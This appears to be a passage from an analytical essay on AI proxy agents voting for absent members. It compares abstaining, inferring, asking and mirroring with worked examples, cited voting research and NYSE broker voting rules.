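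A voter whose ballot is empty approves nothing, so her weight is never reduced. After missing five rounds, she returns with a weight of 6, even if she would have liked all five decisions. Her abstention here gives her extra weight at the expense of people who kept voting, whereas under a votes-cast majority it would give extra weight to other people.

In the simulations, empty ballots made Perpetual Consensus and a related rule, Perpetual Quota, less fair on two measures. Voters' influence became more unequal, and some voters went longer without a decision they approved. Plain approval voting sometimes benefited, because the minority could win when enough of the majority was absent.

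Shah and colleagues then gave each absent voter an artificial delegate, which estimated her preferences from her past ballots. Fairness stayed fairly stable until voters were absent more than about half the time. Beyond that, the delegates had too few past ballots to learn from, so they became less reliable for the voters who were absent most often.

The test conditions were favourable. The simulated voters chose by weighing an option's features, with a little random noise, and the delegates learned by fitting the same kind of formula. Majority and minority members were also equally likely to be absent. Real voters' choices follow such a formula less closely, and those who stay away may want different things from those who vote.

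### When a proxy should ask

In Buterin's proposal for personal voting agents, the agent votes if it is sure how its principal would vote, and asks her if it is unsure and the issue is important. The proposal leaves open what the agent should do when it is unsure and the issue is unimportant.

The values from the last section help to fill this gap. There, a right vote was worth 1, a wrong vote −*w* and an abstention 0. Multiply them all by *V*, the importance of the issue, and let *c* be the cost of interrupting the principal. If right and wrong votes matter equally, so that *w* is 1, voting on the best guess is worth *V*(2*r* − 1). An answer makes the vote worth *V*, so asking is worthwhile when:

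2*V*(1 − *r*) > *c*

Whether a proxy should ask depends on the importance of the vote multiplied by the proxy's doubt, so high importance can make up for low doubt, and vice versa. Suppose a proxy is 60% sure how its principal would vote on bicycle racks, and the racks matter just enough to her to justify asking. If it is 95% sure how she would vote on selling the garden, its doubt is one eighth as large (5% instead of 40%), so it should still ask if the garden matters to her more than eight times as much as the racks.

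If the issue is too minor to justify a question, or the principal doesn't reply, the proxy must choose between its best guess and abstention. As before, it should guess only if *r* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*).

Asking also needs many replies to change the result by itself. If the sixty silent members answer in proportion to their real views, every 15 answers reduce the yes side's lead by four votes, so thirty must answer to erase the lead of eight. If 30% reply, similar to the turnout of individual shareholders, the proposal still passes.

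The answers could have more influence if the operator also used them to vote for members who weren't asked. Suppose thirty silent members, chosen at random, answer. If only those thirty vote, the proposal correctly fails about 61% of the time. If the other thirty proxies vote in the same proportions as the answers, it fails about 91% of the time. With fifteen answers extended in this way, it fails 73% of the time. But the operator would be voting for people who never replied, and the people who do reply are rarely a random sample.

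Combining questions with guesses is more promising, because each answer reduces how accurate the remaining guesses need to be. The table is based on the assumptions that the people who answer have the same mix of views as the other silent members, and that the guesses aren't biased toward either side.

| Share of the sixty who answer | Accuracy needed on the rest to bring the sides level |
|---|---|
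| None | 75% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

The effort of answering also affects whose views count. Meir and Ghalme model people who vote only if they think their influence on the result justifies the effort. If people judge their influence accurately, then in a large electorate only those who find voting effortless take part. The option with more supporters among them wins, even if most people prefer the other. A proxy should solve this problem by making voting almost effortless. But if it votes only on explicit instructions, the people who find it easy to write instructions decide the result.

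Overestimating one's influence doesn't necessarily help. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Ghalme and Meir, 2024), an earlier version of the work, shows that if people's sense of influence depends strongly on how close the race looks, the better-supported option can still lose some of the time, however large the electorate is. People drop out once one side pulls ahead, which keeps turnout on both sides so close that chance can decide the winner. If the dependence is weak, the better-supported option almost surely wins.

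A proxy can reduce the effort by asking broad questions in advance. On *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform for group discussions, an AI agent interviews each user about her views and then takes part when she is away. She can inspect and correct what it produces at any time. This arrangement would suit a proxy well, as long as the principal sees the planned vote before voting closes, because she can't correct it after the organisation has counted it.

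Principals could also say in advance what should happen if their proxy fails. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) describes a system in which each voter ranks several delegates and can add a fallback ballot. In its example, six of ten voters prefer the same option, but a popular delegate abstains, five votes are lost and the other option wins. With backups, the majority's option wins. In experiments based on real voting data, backups reduced the share of votes lost when popular delegates failed, from 26% to 3%.

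A ranked list of delegates works even on an issue that nobody foresaw, unlike a fallback ballot. A flat owner can tell her proxy to vote as Ann does if it doesn't know the owner's wishes, or as Ben does if Ann hasn't voted. But the list would give little protection if every delegate on it relied on the same AI model.

### Mirroring gives the same winner under a votes-cast majority

Let *Y* and *N* be the instructed yes and no votes, and *M* the number of uninstructed votes. When the uninstructed votes mirror the instructed ones, the yes total becomes:

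*Y* + *M* × *Y*/(*Y* + *N*) = *Y* × (1 + *M*/(*Y* + *N*))

The no total grows by the same factor, so mirroring and abstention give the same winner under a votes-cast majority, apart from rounding. The same is true of any threshold that is a share of votes cast, such as two-thirds. In the running example, the factor is 2.5, which turns 24 to 16 into 60 to 40.

Rules that depend on the number of votes, and not only on their proportions, can separate the two options.

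| Rule | Sixty proxies abstain | Sixty proxies mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Votes-cast majority | Passes, 24 to 16 | Passes, 60 to 40 |
| Absolute majority | Fails, 24 of 100 | Passes, 60 of 100 |
| Participation quorum of 50, abstentions not counted | Void, turnout of 40 | Passes, turnout of 100 |
| Approval quorum of 25 | Fails, 24 yes votes | Passes, 60 yes votes |

Mirroring has the same 14-point bias as abstention, and it can also help a proposal meet a threshold meant to ensure broad support. The 24 requests for a yes vote become 60 yes votes, an absolute majority of the organisation, although only 46 members want the proposal. The published result of 60 to 40 on full turnout also looks much more convincing than 24 to 16. An organisation that allows mirroring should report the mirrored votes separately.

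A company that holds all the uninstructed votes in a single block can cast 60% of them for yes without linking any vote to a person. Sixty separate proxies each have one vote, which they can't split, so 36 would have to vote yes and 24 no. If they were chosen at random, only about 28 of the 60 (47%) would vote as their principals wanted, slightly fewer than if each proxy had tossed a coin.

### Mirroring people who are similar

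A proxy can do better by mirroring people who resemble its principal. In the earlier example, long-standing members mostly favoured the proposal, while newer members mostly opposed it and were less likely to leave instructions. If each silent member's proxy mirrors instructed members who joined around the same time, the ten proxies for long-standing members vote 7 to 3 and the fifty for newer members vote 15 to 35. Adding the instructed votes gives a total of 46 to 54, which exactly matches the members' actual preferences. If silence depends on the preference itself, this method gives 60 to 40, the same as ordinary mirroring.

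*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which each inactive voter follows the active voter with the closest position. Suppose a large group is choosing a monthly charge between 0 and 10, and its members' preferences are spread evenly over that range. The fairest choice is the median, 5. Only three people vote, for 1, 2 and 6, and the median of their votes is 2. If everyone else follows the nearest of the three, 15% follow the person who voted for 1, 25% the person who voted for 2 and 60% the person who voted for 6. The group then chooses 6, which is much closer than 2 to the members' median preference.

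Cohensius and colleagues prove that when a group takes the median of positions on a line, having each inactive voter follow the nearest active voter never gives a worse result than leaving inactive voters out. This is because the weighted median is then always the position of the active voter closest to the median of all voters.

When there are many separate yes-or-no issues, having inactive voters follow the nearest active voter can produce worse results than letting them abstain. In the model, as the number of issues grows, most inactive voters end up following the one active voter who agrees with the majority most often. She then decides everything, and the group loses the benefit of combining several people's votes. Following her is still better than abstaining if there are very few active voters or if opinion is almost evenly divided. In tests on real data from French election ballots,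 sushi preferences and students' course choices, following the nearest voter usually reduced errors, and no single voter took over.

A proxy can use this method only if it knows enough about its principal to find someone similar. The more the proxy knows, the closer the method comes to inference, and like inference, it then has trouble with people whose views are unusual for their group.

### Uninstructed shares at stockbrokers

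For decades, stockbrokers have held shares for customers who often ignore requests for voting instructions. Rule 452 of the New York Stock Exchange lets a broker vote these shares on routine matters, such as approving the company's choice of auditor, if the customer hasn't sent instructions in time. The broker can't vote without instructions on more contentious matters, including the election of directors.

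Like Buterin's rule, this one depends on how important the question is, but it lets the broker vote on minor questions without the customer's instruction and requires that instruction on major ones. If the customer doesn't respond, her shares aren't voted on the major question, although the broker's vote on a routine item can still help the meeting reach its quorum.

Some brokers use proportional voting on routine matters: they vote uninstructed shares in the same proportions as the instructions they received from other customers. This mirrors a narrower group than the market mirroring described by Hu and colleagues. If small investors at one broker oppose a proposal while big funds support it, mirroring the broker's customers produces mostly no votes, while mirroring the whole market produces mostly yes votes. The customers who gave the broker instructions are probably a better guide than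 the whole market to what its silent customers think.

### The four options side by side

The table shows biases for the running example, measured against the 46% of members who want the proposal. The figure for inference assumes 85% accuracy, with errors equally likely in either direction. The figure for asking assumes that 30% of the silent members reply, that their views are typical, and that the other proxies abstain.

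| Option | Bias in the yes share | Risk of misattribution | Burden on the principal | Effect on quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 14 points too high | No false yes or no, but the record may suggest that she had no view | None | Helps a participation quorum only if abstentions count, and usually can't help an approval quorum |
| Infer | About 2 points too high, but much larger in either direction if errors lean one way | About one inferred vote in seven is wrong | Little per vote, but she must share information about herself | Every vote counts as turnout, and wrong yes votes can help meet an approval quorum |
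| Ask | About 7 points too high | Very low for people who answer | Highest, and it grows with every question | Only people who answer add to turnout, unless abstentions count |
| Mirror | 14 points too high | About half the votes are wrong if each is recorded under a name, and none is attributed if they are cast as a block | None | Every vote counts as turnout, and a minority's yes votes can multiply enough to meet an approval quorum |
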